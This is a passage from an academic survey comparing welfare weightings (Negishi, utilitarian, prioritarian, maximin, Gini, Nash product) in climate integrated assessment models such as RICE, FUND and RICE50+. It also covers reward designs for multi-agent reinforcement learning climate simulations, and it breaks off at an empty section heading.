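The reply that the weighting is descriptive is weakest when modellers use the results to judge policies, as Nordhaus and Yang did in the paper that introduced RICE. Their efficient mitigation rates for 2000 were 17% for China, slightly below 9% for the United States and about 7% for Japan. The United Nations climate convention expected major cuts from rich countries and none at first from developing ones. Nordhaus and Yang called this "exactly the opposite of the efficient solution". They limited the claim to "pure economic efficiency", but they were still judging how governments had divided the burden.

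The division of mitigation also depends on the weights. In their data, China's income per person in 1990 was 2% of the American level. With logarithmic utility, no transfers and income standing in for consumption, the utilitarian rule would set China's carbon price at about a fiftieth of the American one. Their figures use market exchange rates, which tend to exaggerate the gap in living standards, but the United States would still have the higher price if the gap were smaller. The planner would move mitigation from China towards the rich countries, as the convention did. Without transfers, that division can also be efficient, meaning that no region could gain without another losing.

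Nordhaus's later results raise the same difficulty. He estimates that the optimal policy in the 2010 version of RICE would raise the present value of world income by $9.1 trillion, and that holding warming to 2 °C would reduce this gain by almost half, which he calls a significant economic penalty. The estimate adds up dollars regardless of who receives them. He also describes the social cost of carbon as a guidepost for policy makers who want an economically efficient carbon price. That qualification is fair, but a minister who reads "optimal" or "penalty" could easily take these words as judgements about human welfare. As Lang points out, normative conclusions from such a model need a normative justification for its weights, which the market interpretation doesn't supply.

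A second defence is that climate policy should be efficient and governments should deal with inequality by other means. Lang gives two reasons why this usually fails. The efficient amount of mitigation depends on the distribution of wealth, because people's willingness to pay for it varies with income. And if governments don't make transfers to the poor region, it still bears the costs that the efficient plan assigned to it.

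Lang reports that Abbott and Fenichel (2014) objected that modellers tend to introduce the weights in technical language, with little open discussion of the ethics. Stanton gives the example of "equalizing the shadow price of capital", a phrase that few readers would recognize as a decision about rich and poor. She thinks it extremely likely that many users of the results don't know about the weights, but she cites no survey. The market interpretation doesn't answer this complaint and, if anything, gives modellers a reason to explain the weights clearly, so that nobody mistakes a simulated market for a recommendation. Nordhaus does explain them, but in the sections on model structure and algorithms, which someone looking for a carbon price may not read.

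Stanton proposes four remedies: disclose the weights and their effects, drop them and accept redistribution, openly maximize money, or use models that don't maximize welfare. She favours publishing results both with and without the weights. The second option is less stark than she describes, since a modeller can drop the weights without having the planner equalize world incomes. Lang chooses the welfare function on ethical grounds and then adds political limits, such as a ban on transfers, as separate constraints. This makes the ban visible, and another modeller can relax it to allow for the aid and climate finance that rich countries do provide.

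Nordhaus also defends his approach by arguing that a model with no climate damage should produce no climate policy. Otherwise, its "optimal" policy would partly correct some other defect in the model. Utilitarian weights also pass this test if the model rules out transfers, because mitigation without damage only costs money and the planner chooses none. Once damage exists, though, the utilitarian planner uses carbon prices to reduce the burden on poor regions, and people who think climate policy should not be used for this purpose will object.

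Utilitarian weights assume that utility can be compared between people, which many economists have denied since Lionel Robbins attacked such comparisons in 1932. They do not account for past emissions. They also give the worst-off no priority beyond what follows from diminishing marginal utility, unlike the maximin and prioritarian functions that some modellers prefer. Their advantage over Negishi weights as a basis for advice is that people can recognize and argue about their moral premise, which is that everyone's welfare counts equally.

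## What different weights do to the computed mitigation path

Switching from Negishi to utilitarian weights changes who cuts emissions far more than it changes how much the world cuts. In Lang's runs of RICE, total emissions are 5% lower with utilitarian weights than with Negishi weights if all regions must have the same carbon price, and 21% lower if prices may differ. In the second case, the American price is almost 70 times the African one. Other models also produce large regional differences, but total emissions fall in only some of them.

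### What the planner may do

If a utilitarian planner could transfer money freely between regions, it would set one carbon price for all of them, and that price would only have to correct for climate damage. Without transfers, the planner has to protect poor regions by setting a lower carbon price there, so that they cut emissions less.

The planner has even fewer options if there are no transfers and every region must have the same carbon price. It can't lower the price for South without lowering it for North, so it has to work out whether a higher or lower world price would be better for the poor on balance. Lang doubts that this restriction is realistic, because actual carbon prices already differ widely between countries, but it allows a clean comparison with the Negishi planner, which also ends up with one price and no transfers. Any difference between the two results therefore comes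 from the weights alone. In Bourany's model, inequality raises the best uniform carbon tax by about 45% compared with a world with free transfers.

Defenders of Negishi weights say the weights keep climate policy separate from global inequality. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026), in *Coase Meets Negishi*, show that this separation is consistent with more than one efficient outcome, because different property rights, from a right to pollute to a right to no pollution, justify different welfare weights. If people had a right to an undamaged climate, emitters would owe them compensation, and paying it would not count as redistribution. Modellers therefore have to decide who holds the right before they can say which weights leave inequality alone.

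### Why theory leaves the direction open

Utilitarian weights give more importance to South's climate damage, which favours a higher carbon price. They also give more importance to South's abatement costs, which favours a lower one. Lang proves that the utilitarian uniform price is higher than the Negishi price exactly when

d_S / d_N > s_N / s_S

where d is the damage that one more tonne does in a region, in dollars, and s is the slope of the region's marginal abatement cost curve. A region with a steep curve makes few extra cuts when the price rises, so it bears little of the extra cost. South therefore gains from a higher world price if it suffers a lot of damage or has a steep cost curve.

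Inequality aversion doesn't appear in this condition, so it affects how far apart the two prices are but not which is higher. In Lang's example, North is 3.2 times as rich per person as South, South has 3.7 times as many people, and the two regions' cost curves have the same shape relative to the size of their economies. If a tonne destroys twice as large a share of South's economy as of North's, the utilitarian price is 16% higher than the Negishi price at alpha 1 and 22% higher at alpha 1.5. If it destroys half as large a share, the utilitarian price is 17% lower at alpha 1 and 23% lower at alpha 1.5. Doubling the income gap widens both differences, to 39% higher and 33% lower at alpha 1.5.

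A planner who cares more about the poor may choose a lower carbon price. When prices can differ by region, total mitigation is more likely to rise, because the condition for an increase in that case measures damage in utility.

### One dollar, one vote

Lang's averages of the regions' preferred world prices, weighted by wealth or by population, make the weights more intuitive. They hold only if the damage from an extra tonne stays constant and an economy ten times as large makes ten times as many extra cuts when the price rises.

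In the earlier example, North and South have equal populations, North's economy is ten times as large, and a tonne does 20 dollars of damage in North and 30 in South. If the world price rises enough to cut 11 more tonnes, North cuts ten and South cuts one. South avoids 11 × 30 = 330 dollars of damage for the one tonne it cuts, so it prefers a world price of 330 dollars. North avoids 11 × 20 = 220 dollars of damage for the ten tonnes it cuts, so it prefers a price of 22 dollars.

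Weighting these preferences by wealth gives the Negishi price, (10 × 22 + 1 × 330) / 11 = 50 dollars. Weighting them by population gives (22 + 330) / 2 = 176 dollars, which is approximately the utilitarian uniform price if utility is logarithmic. Lang therefore compares Negishi weights to "one dollar, one vote" and utilitarian weights to "one person, one vote".

The second comparison is looser than the first. With alpha at 1.5, as in RICE, a poor region's preference counts for more than its share of the population. The rule also averages the preferred prices, whereas a majority vote would pick the median. The comparison still shows why the choice of weights matters, though it usually looks technical.

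### The results in RICE

Lang used a 2010 version of RICE that has 12 regions and runs from 2005 to 2595. Savings rates are fixed, so the planner chooses only how much each region mitigates. Lang solved the model with Negishi weights, with utilitarian weights and a uniform price, and with utilitarian weights and prices that may differ between regions. Lang solved each case with a rate of pure time preference of 1.5% a year, which Nordhaus favours, and again with 0.1%, which the economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2006 review for the British government.

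| | Negishi | Utilitarian, one price | Utilitarian, different prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time preference 1.5%** | | | |
| Carbon price in 2025, dollars per tonne of CO2 | 25 | 29 | 5 (Africa) to 338 (United States) |
| Peak warming | 3.00 °C | 2.93 °C | 2.60 °C |
| Cumulative industrial emissions compared with Negishi | | −5% | −21% |
| **Time preference 0.1%** | | | |
| Carbon price in 2025, dollars per tonne of CO2 | 100 | 121 | 23 (Africa) to a full phase-out in the five richest regions |
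| Peak warming | 1.84 °C | 1.73 °C | 1.59 °C |
| Cumulative industrial emissions compared with Negishi | | −13% | −27% |

At the higher time preference, the uniform price is about 15% higher under utilitarian weights, but this lowers peak warming by only 0.07 °C. Letting prices differ by region has a much larger effect. The European Union's price is 199 dollars, China's is 32 and India's is 10. Most regions, including China, pay more than the Negishi price of 25 dollars. The poorest three regions emit more than under Negishi weights, but the extra cuts elsewhere outweigh this.

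In Lang's calculation, the switch to different prices lowers rich regions' welfare summed over the whole run, although every region consumes more after 2150 because there is less climate damage. The four poorest regions are better off in every period. Consumption per person changes little compared with the gap between rich and poor, so the world remains about as unequal as before, even though the burden is fairer by the utilitarian planner's standard.

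Africa accounts for the difference between the two uniform prices. It has the largest marginal damage relative to its economy, the fastest population growth, and a Negishi weight in 2025 about one-seventieth of the American one. Africa's preferred world price is 64 dollars, the highest of any region, compared with 30 for the United States and 7 for Russia. When Lang removed Africa from the utilitarian welfare function, peak warming returned to 3.00 °C, the Negishi result. The same happened when Africa stayed in but was given the American damage function for temperature.

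These two tests make the 15% figure look fragile, since it depends on how RICE's builders estimated one region's losses. They also show that a poor region doesn't necessarily prefer a high price. India's preferred price is 29 dollars, slightly below the American one, while the European Union's is 63 dollars, partly because its cost curve is steep.

### Allowing some transfers

Governments do make some transfers, so a complete ban is too strict. *Welfare-Maximizing Climate Policy and the Role of Climate Finance* (Lang, 2024), an earlier draft of the same study, added the 100 billion dollars a year that rich countries promised to mobilize for developing countries. In the model, the four richest regions pay in proportion to their output, the amount grows with their economies, and the recipients spend the money on mitigation.

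The transfer raises the utilitarian uniform price for 2025 from 29 to 54 dollars, whereas changing the weights raised it by only 4 dollars. If prices may differ between regions, cumulative emissions are 31% below the Negishi level and peak warming is around 2.4 °C. The planner chooses more mitigation because poor people bear less of its cost. A Negishi planner would have no reason to make the transfer.

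Governments could achieve something similar by giving each region permits for the emissions that the utilitarian plan with different prices assigns to it, then letting rich regions buy permits from poor ones. Trade would bring the prices together, but the poorest countries would bear less of the burden than under a single price from the start, because they would be paid for their permits. Lang notes that trade would raise welfare further. Most of the redistribution would come from the initial allocation, which rich countries would still have to accept.

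### Growth and patience

A region pays for mitigation now and avoids damage decades later, so the planner also has to compare today's rich and poor with their descendants. In *Optimal Global Dynamic Carbon Abatement*, Anthoff (2011) derives how a utilitarian planner without transfers discounts future damage. The discount rate depends on the growth rate between the paying region's consumption today and the damaged region's consumption in the future.

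Suppose that North's consumption per person grows by 1% a year from 50,000 dollars, and South's by 3% a year from 5,000. In fifty years, South will consume about 21,900 dollars per person, more than four times as much as today but less than half of what North consumes now. With logarithmic utility and a time preference of 1%, a dollar of damage in South in fifty years has the following value today:

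- 1.39 dollars, if North pays to prevent it
- 0.14 dollars, if South pays
- 0.32 dollars under Negishi weights, whoever pays, if the planner discounts by the growth of average consumption

North's discount rate is negative because its money would go to people who will still be poorer than those paying. South has good reason to wait, since the money would come from people much poorer than their descendants.

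Faster economic growth in South therefore usually weakens the utilitarian case for a higher uniform price. Faster population growth strengthens it, because more people will suffer the damage. Lang calculated both effects for two periods fifty years apart, with damage destroying an equal share of each economy and alpha at 1.5. If South's population grows by 2% a year, North's doesn't grow, and consumption per person grows by 2% a year in both regions, the utilitarian price is 29% higher than the Negishi price. If consumption per person in South grows by 4% a year instead, the utilitarian price is only 16% higher. In RICE, Africa's population and economy both grow fast, so the two effects work in opposite directions there.

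A lower time preference makes the weights matter more, because it counts damage that falls late and disproportionately on the poor more heavily. In Lang's results, utilitarian weights with a uniform price reduce emissions by 5% at the higher time preference and 13% at the lower one. But time preference has a larger effect on warming than the weights do. Under Negishi weights, lowering time preference from 1.5% to 0.1% reduces peak warming by 1.16 °C.

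### A different answer from FUND

Anthoff's numerical results come from FUND, a model with 16 regions. With a time preference of 1% and alpha equal to 1, the Negishi planner sets a 2005 price of 23 dollars per tonne of carbon (about 6 dollars per tonne of CO2) in every region. The utilitarian planner's prices range from under 2 dollars in sub-Saharan Africa to 179 in Japan and South Korea. China's price starts at 12 dollars, about half the uniform price, but its economy grows so fast in the scenario that its price reaches 194 dollars by 2100, when the uniform price is 148.

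Total emission cuts in 2050 stay at around 19% and are slightly smaller under utilitarian weights. Many of FUND's cheap cuts are in fairly poor regions such as the former Soviet Union. Utilitarian weights count the costs to people in these regions more heavily, so the planner leaves out some of these cuts. This outweighs the effect of also counting damage in poor regions more heavily.

The direction depends on alpha, however. Anthoff calculated warming by 2100 for several values, with 3.17 °C if there is no climate policy. Each cell gives the Negishi result first and the utilitarian result second:

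| Time preference | Alpha 1 | Alpha 1.5 | Alpha 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.34 / 2.41 °C | 2.75 / 2.65 °C | 2.98 / 2.69 °C |
| 1% | 2.91 / 2.92 °C | 3.03 / 2.96 °C | 3.09 / 2.95 °C |
| 3% | 3.12 / 3.12 °C | 3.13 / 3.13 °C | 3.14 / 3.13 °C |

At alpha 1.5, which Lang uses, the utilitarian planner allows less warming in FUND too, except at the highest time preference, where the weights make almost no difference. So Anthoff and Lang seem to conflict at least partly because they use different alphas. In *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development*, Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues (2021) used two leading models and also found lower peak warming under utilitarianism than under cost minimization. They say this is because mitigation harms people less when the planner decides where it happens on utilitarian grounds.

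In Anthoff's table, a higher alpha mostly leads to more warming. A higher alpha makes the planner care more about poor regions, but also less willing to ask people today to pay for richer descendants. Because one parameter controls both, it is hard to tell which moral view produced a result.

### RICE50+ separates the two kinds of inequality

Gazzotti, Emmerling and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies*, avoid this problem in RICE50+, a model with 57 regions. For each period, they first calculate

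equivalent consumption = [sum of population share × c^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ))

Equivalent consumption is the amount per person that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. Gamma (γ) sets the aversion to inequality between regions. For North and South, equivalent consumption is 27,500 dollars at gamma 0, about 21,700 at 0.5 and about 9,100 at 2. A separate parameter, fixed at 1.45, governs comparisons between periods. At gamma 0, the planner maximizes average world consumption, which is one of the remedies Stanton proposed. When gamma is also 1.45, the formula becomes the standard utilitarian one.

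Gazzotti and colleagues varied gamma from 0 to 2 and time preference from 0.1% to 3%, along with assumptions about economic development and climate damage. If all regions cooperate, average warming in 2100 is 1.80 °C, with most results between 1.53 and 2.31 °C. If each region pursues its own interest, the average is about 3 °C.

Changing gamma barely affects global temperature, but it does affect who pays. At gamma 0, a region's mitigation costs rise by 0.2 percentage points of GDP for every 10,000 dollars it is poorer per person, while at 1.45 they fall by 0.6 points. The temperature probably moves so little because most cooperating regions already cut their emissions nearly as much as the model allows by 2050, which leaves little room for further cuts.

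Even under the optimal policy, climate change greatly increases inequality. Gazzotti and colleagues measure the ratio of the income of the richest tenth of the world's population to that of the poorest tenth, ignoring differences within regions. In 2100, this ratio is 117% higher under cooperation than it would be without climate change, and 148% higher if full cooperation starts only in 2030. The ratio still tends to fall over the century because poor countries catch up economically, but it falls much less than it would without climate change.

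A higher gamma improves this only slightly. The planner can lower a poor region's mitigation costs, but it can't pay for the region's climate damage, which exceeds 20% of GDP in the poorest countries. Mitigation has little visible effect on temperature before about 2050, which is too late to prevent much of this damage. The model also assumes that warming slows economic growth, so losses accumulate from year to year. This assumption matters a great deal, since under one alternative estimate, which projects losses for all countries, inequality under cooperation ends up about 5% lower than without climate change.

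### Optimal plans and actual governments

A modeller can change the weights and hold everything else fixed, so these runs can show how much of a recommended carbon price comes from a value judgement. They can't predict what governments will agree to, because no region in the model can refuse the planner's orders.

Anthoff acknowledges that he ignores incentives, and expects neither the uniform nor the differentiated policy to be adopted in its pure form. He points out that rich countries have pushed in negotiations for equal marginal costs, for instance through unlimited permit trading under the Kyoto Protocol. He thinks large transfers through permit allocation are at least as hard to achieve.

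The runs in which each region pursues its own interest are somewhat closer to actual policy. Gazzotti and colleagues compared their results with countries' 2030 pledges under the Paris Agreement, and most pledges were nearer to the self-interested path than to the cooperative one. The European Union pledged considerably more than most, but still less than the cooperative path would require. India's pledge, around 10%, was below even the level the model calculated to be in India's own interest.

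## Objectives that give priority to the worst-off

A utilitarian planner favours poor regions only because an extra dollar does more good there. Some people think the worst-off have a stronger claim to help even when helping others would do just as much good. A designer who agrees can replace the weighted sum of utilities with a formula that gives the worst-off this priority. Several formulas do this, and they can rank the same plans differently.

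### Three plans

Suppose North and South have equal populations and a planner must choose between three climate plans. Consumption per person would be 50,000 dollars in North and 5,000 in South under plan A, 49,000 and 5,200 under plan B, and 46,000 and 5,300 under plan C. In the table, N and S are consumption per person in North and South, and the best score in each row is in bold.

| Objective | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
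|---|---|---|---|
| Total consumption: N + S | **55,000** | 54,200 | 51,300 |
| Sum of logarithms: ln N + ln S | 10.8198 + 8.5172 = 19.3370 | 10.7996 + 8.5564 = **19.3560** | 10.7364 + 8.5755 = 19.3119 |
| Product: N × S, in millions | 250.0 | **254.8** | 243.8 |
| Generalised Gini: 0.9 × the lower + 0.1 × the higher | 4,500 + 5,000 = 9,500 | 4,680 + 4,900 = **9,580** | 4,770 + 4,600 = 9,370 |
| Inequality aversion of 2: −1/N − 1/S, in millionths | −20.0 − 200.0 = −220.0 | −20.4 − 192.3 = −212.7 | −21.7 − 188.7 = **−210.4** |
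| Maximin: the lower of N and S | 5,000 | 5,200 | **5,300** |

Moving from A to B costs North five dollars for every dollar South gains, and moving from B to C costs it 30. The choice of objective therefore depends on how much North should give up to help South. With the standard utility function, A is best if alpha is below about 0.7, C if it is above about 1.5, and B in between.

### Counting welfare for more when it is low

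Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in welfare matters more, the worse off the person who receives it. Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*, express it as

score = the sum over all people of g(u(c) − u(c₀))

where g(x) = x^(1−k)/(1−k), or ln x if k is 1. The parameter k sets the degree of priority, and at k = 0 the formula becomes utilitarian. The zero level, c₀, is the consumption at which the formula sets a person's welfare to zero.

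With logarithmic utility set to zero at 500 dollars, welfare under plan A is ln(50,000/500) = 4.6 in North and ln(5,000/500) = 2.3 in South. An extra dollar adds ten times as much welfare in South as in North. At k = 1, each unit of welfare also counts twice as much in South because South has half as much welfare, so an extra dollar there counts 20 times as much as in North. At k = 2, it counts 40 times as much. Plan B is best at k = 1, and plan C narrowly beats it at k = 2.

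A utilitarian could also reach C by choosing an alpha of 2. Alpha would then describe how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer, which is partly a question of fact, whereas k is a purely ethical parameter. *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich, 2015) sets out the moral case for preferring a prioritarian function to a utilitarian one.

Adler and colleagues used RICE to calculate a prioritarian social cost of carbon without discounting for time. This cost is the loss of consumption today that would be as bad as the damage from one tonne of emissions, so it depends on which region's consumption is used to measure it. Measured in American consumption, it was between 2,000 and 5,100 dollars, depending on the curvature of utility. It was far lower in African consumption because losing a dollar does much more harm in Africa.

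These figures exceed the utilitarian figures calculated with a 1% time preference, at least when the curvature of utility is 0.5 or more. But they also leave out the time discount, which tends to raise the social cost of carbon. Priority for the worse-off tends to lower it if the people who pay today are poorer than those who benefit later, so the higher figures don't show that priority by itself strengthens the case for mitigation. If Africa pays, more priority always lowers the figure, because Africa today is poorer than any region in RICE's future. Adler and colleagues note that RICE assumes growth everywhere and that climate damage might prevent it in poor regions.

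Giving priority to the worst-off can also limit how much the present generation must sacrifice, which economists usually do through time preference. With no discounting and a linear utility function, utilitarianism requires enormous sacrifices from people alive today. Adler and colleagues found that a k of just 0.3 was enough to avoid this, because further sacrifice would make the present generation worse off and so give its welfare more weight.

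### Looking only at the worst-off

Maximin takes priority to its limit. The score is the welfare of whoever has least:

score = the lowest u(c) of any region

The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. (He proposed this for the institutions of a single society and rejected a global version.) Giving priority to the worst-off differs from seeking equality. If both regions had 4,000 dollars per person, they would be equal, but everyone would be poorer than under plans A, B and C, so a maximin planner would rank the equal plan last. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) describes this kind of "leveling down" as a well-known problem with fairness measures that demand equality.

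However, the same planner would prefer a plan with 6,000 dollars in North and 5,301 in South to plan C, even though each Northerner would lose 40,000 dollars and each Southerner would gain 1 dollar. In a model with twelve regions, the score would usually depend only on the worst-off region.

Climate policy adds a problem of timing, because mitigation mostly helps people later, while the poorest people across all periods in RICE are today's Africans. A planner who applied maximin to everyone who ever lives in the model and could make no transfers would spare Africa any cost now and be indifferent to almost everything else, including how much rich regions mitigate.

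Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre, in *A dynamic analysis of human welfare in a warming planet*, apply maximin to generations. They reject discounted utilitarianism and first maximise the welfare of the worst-off generation, using an index that emphasises education, knowledge and the environment as well as consumption. Their second criterion allows for sustained growth. Lang lists their work among the Rawlsian variants in climate economics. Maximin across generations protects later generations from earlier ones, but it doesn't determine how North and South should divide the costs within one generation.

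A designer who applies maximin to learning agents must also make sure that the lowest reward belongs to the worst-off people. In RICE-N, it may not, because a very poor region with a large population can receive a higher reward than a rich region with a small one. Maximising the lower of these two rewards would help the rich region. Dividing each reward by population would avoid this mistake.

### Weights that depend on rank

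The generalised Gini function is less extreme than maximin. It sorts the regions' returns from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

score = w₁ × lowest + w₂ × second lowest + … + wₙ × highest

The weights add up to 1, and a lower return never gets less weight than a higher one. Equal weights produce a simple average, and putting all the weight on the lowest return produces maximin. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a version in between, which gives each of the other returns a tiny weight so that they still affect the score.

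These weights are assigned by rank, unlike Negishi weights, which are assigned to particular regions and favour the rich ones. If South overtook North, the large weight would pass to North. The moral idea is that a region's claim depends on how many others are better off, not how much better off they are. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a dollar in South counts nine times as much as one in North, whether North has 50,000 dollars or 5,400. In the example, A is best if South's weight is below 0.83, and C is best if it is above 0.97.

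Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, used a closely related objective in an early simulation with learning agents. The agents gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses for income, while a planner learned what taxes to set. The planner's objective was the product of equality and productivity:

score = [1 − Gini index × n/(n − 1)] × total income

where n is the number of agents. For two agents, this simplifies to twice the lower income, so it ranks the three plans exactly as maximin does. With more agents, it becomes a generalised Gini function (apart from a constant factor) whose weights fall in equal steps to zero for the richest agent. An extra dollar for the richest agent adds nothing to the score.

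The factor n/(n − 1) stretches the equality measure so that it can reach zero. Without this factor, A would win in the example, with a score of 32,500 against 32,300 for B and 30,950 for C. The factor matters less as the number of agents grows.

The learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% compared with a leading formula from tax theory. They had a higher top rate and larger net subsidies for low incomes. They performed well even though the agents learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods. Stephan Zheng and Sunil Srinivasa, who co-wrote the paper, later helped to build RICE-N, where no central authority can tax anyone.

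### The product and its zero point

Maximising the product of the regions' returns gives the same plan as maximising the sum of their logarithms. If the returns are consumption per person and the regions have equal populations, this is the utilitarian sum with alpha equal to 1. The product becomes a separate objective when a designer applies it to utilities or to the total rewards of learning agents.

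Proportional fairness treats equal percentage changes as morally equal. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) defines an outcome as proportionally fair if no alternative has percentage gains that outweigh its percentage losses. Plan B passes this test because switching to A would give North 2.0% more but South 3.8% less, and switching to C would give South 1.9% more but North 6.1% less.

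The product is also zero if any region gets nothing, however well the others do. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) gives this as a reason for using the product. The benchmark's planner must keep every payoff slightly above zero, because zero has no logarithm.

The product has a real advantage over a sum when regions measure their rewards in different units. If a designer multiplies South's reward by 100, the product for every plan also rises by a factor of 100, so their order stays the same. But adding or subtracting a constant can change the order, which means someone has to decide where zero is. In the example, moving it can make any of the three plans best:

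- If zero means no consumption at all, B is best.
- If zero is 4,900 dollars in both regions, perhaps as a minimum for a decent life, the products are 4.5, 13.2 and 16.4 million, so C is best.
- If zero is what each region would have without an agreement, say 45,000 dollars in North and 4,000 in South, the products are 5.0, 4.8 and 1.3 million, so A is best.

The third version is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the gains from an agreement. It protects North's wealth because that wealth forms part of North's fallback. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that designers have to specify this fallback but usually leave it implicit.

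The same paper shows how maximising the product of utilities can disadvantage someone whose utility levels off quickly as their share grows. In its example, two agents divide a pie, and one agent's utility equals its share while the other's equals the square root of its share. Maximising the product gives the first agent two-thirds of the pie, while equalising their utilities gives it about 62%. The paper calls the choice between these rules a choice of axiom, which better optimisation cannot settle.

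For some climate simulations, the product of the regions' rewards is not a usable objective without an adjustment. In the simulation by Moll-Elsborg and colleagues, for example, every reward is negative. If four regions each score −21.78, the product is about 225,000. If they each score −30, it rises to 810,000, although every region is worse off.

The prioritarian formula also depends on its zero level. At k = 1, raising that level from 500 to 2,191 dollars, the highest value Adler and colleagues tested, makes C better than B. In their results, though, the zero level generally affected the social cost of carbon less than k or the curvature of utility did.

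### Enough for everyone

Sufficientarians think justice requires that people have enough, and that inequality above this level is not unjust. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) expresses this as the condition that every group's expected utility must exceed a threshold, t. A planner can then choose the plan with the highest total utility among those that meet the condition.

In the example, a threshold of 4,500 dollars leads to plan A, 5,100 to B and 5,250 to C. No plan meets a threshold of 6,000, so the planner would need another rule, such as minimising the total shortfall. The outcome depends almost entirely on the threshold, and the rule provides no way to choose one.

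In planner runs of JUSTICE with a low threshold, set at the World Bank's former poverty line of 1.25 dollars a day, the planner cut emissions slowly at first and then faster around 2050, which led to more warming by 2100 than under the other ethical rules. The threshold probably did little to restrain the planner, because the model uses average consumption in each region, and few regions have an average near 1.25 dollars a day even if many of their people are that poor.

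A prioritarian planner in the same model kept warming below 2 °C and moved mitigation from poor regions to the United States, Canada, Russia and Europe. The plan labelled utilitarian put most of the burden on sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. This looks like the opposite of Lang's utilitarian result, apparently because the two studies use the label differently. According to its equations, JUSTICE's utilitarian objective averages consumption across regions before applying the utility function, so a dollar counts the same in rich and poor regions. Lang therefore gets part of the effect attributed to prioritarianism in JUSTICE from ordinary utilitarian weights.

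Biswas, Zatarain Salazar and Kwakkel (2026) argue in *Normative Uncertainty Dominates Near-Term Mitigation Policy Decisions in Integrated Assessment Models* that modellers should show the results of different views of justice separately, so that people can see who gains and loses under each. In the three-plan example, a planner who reported only the "optimal" plan would hide this information.

### Why would a self-interested region agree?

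A planner can impose plan B, but North is 1,000 dollars per person better off under A. If North's agent maximises only its own reward, it has no reason to adopt an objective that favours B.

Neither RICE-N nor JUSTICE trains its agents on such an objective, although Rawat notes that the JUSTICE results include a Gini-based equity index. The evidence on agents trained for fairness therefore comes from simpler games.

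Xu and colleagues give each agent the logarithm of its own return plus a fraction of the logarithms of everyone else's. They prove how large this fraction must be for two agents to cooperate. Suppose each agent earns 3 if both cooperate, but one that exploits a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with 1. Cooperation is stable only if the fraction is at least ln(5/3)/ln(3/1), or about 0.46. This threshold also depends on the zero point, since adding 10 to every payoff raises it to 0.86.

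They then trained seven agents in a game called CleanUp, in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and nobody can clean and harvest at the same time. When the agents maximised the sum of everyone's returns, they collected about 40 apples per round. Two agents harvested nearly all of them, and the Gini index was near 0.8. When the agents maximised the sum of the logarithms of those returns, they collected about 120 apples per round and shared them fairly evenly.

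The first group was trained to maximise total apples but found a much worse solution than the second group did, so its training evidently failed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that fairness is three times as efficient. Xu and colleagues suggest that each agent's reward in the first group depended too little on its own actions for it to learn well. In a further test, agents that gave others' returns a weight of 0.7 collected more than fully altruistic ones.

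In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) keep the agents selfish and add a mediator trained to maximise the lowest return. The mediator decides which agent leads at each stage. Leading is profitable, so agents learn to act fairly to be chosen again. In one game, a leader can collect a resource worth 5 to itself and 1 to its follower, or another worth 4 to each. With the mediator, leaders learned to choose the resource worth 4 to each.

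In this game the fair choice also has the higher total, 8 against 6, and the same is true of the other games they tested. The results therefore don't show whether the method would work if helping the worst-off reduced the total, as it does in plans B and C.

The promise of future leadership also stops working at the last step, when an agent has nothing left to lose. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi solve this by letting the mediator threaten to take reward from one agent and give it to another. A climate mediator would need similar power over governments' money, but the committee that oversees compliance with the Paris Agreement is not allowed to punish anyone.

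## Separate, shared and multi-part rewards for learning agents

A designer who wants selfish agents to cooperate can change their rewards. Climate simulations use three designs. Each agent can have its own reward, as in RICE-N. All agents can receive the same number, called a team reward. The reward can also be a vector, a list of numbers (such as one for temperature and one for output) that people weigh against each other later. JUSTICE combines a vector with a team reward.

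### One game under three designs

Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, use a two-region game simple enough to solve by hand. With their numbers multiplied by 100, each region produces 100, spends 30m² to mitigate at rate m, and loses 18 × (2 − the sum of both mitigation rates) to climate damage.

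A region that counts only its own costs and benefits stops at a mitigation rate of 0.3, where a little more would cost it as much as it saves. If it also counted the damage it prevents in the other region, it would raise its rate to 0.6. The regions' combined score would then rise from 144.2 to 149.6.

These regions are identical, so they gain equally from cooperation. Suppose instead that mitigation costs 20m² in South and 60m² in North, with everything else unchanged:

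| Reward | South's mitigation rate | North's mitigation rate | South's score | North's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.45 | 0.15 | 70.75 | 73.45 | 144.20 |
| Team (the sum of both scores) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 69.40 | 80.20 | 149.60 |
| Vector, South's score counted 1.5 times | 0.75 | 0.38 | 73.00 | 75.81 | 148.81 |
| Vector, South's score counted twice | 0.68 | 0.45 | 75.14 | 72.10 | 147.24 |

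The totals for separate and team rewards are the same as in the original game, but South now loses from cooperation. Cutting emissions is cheap in South, so the team reward is highest when South makes most of the cuts. A selfish South would refuse this plan unless North paid it at least 1.35. An agent trained on the team reward wouldn't refuse, because its own region's loss affects its reward only through the total.

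A team reward therefore leaves out the conflict of interest that makes climate negotiations difficult. It can help researchers find out how much the regions could achieve if they all wanted the same thing, but not whether they would agree to it.

With a vector reward, the designer keeps the two regions' scores separate and tries several weightings. Counting South's score 1.5 times leaves both regions better off than with separate rewards. Counting it twice makes North worse off, so North would refuse. People can compare these outcomes before choosing a weighting only because the vector lists each region's score. A vector of world totals would not show how each region fares.

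### Separate rewards

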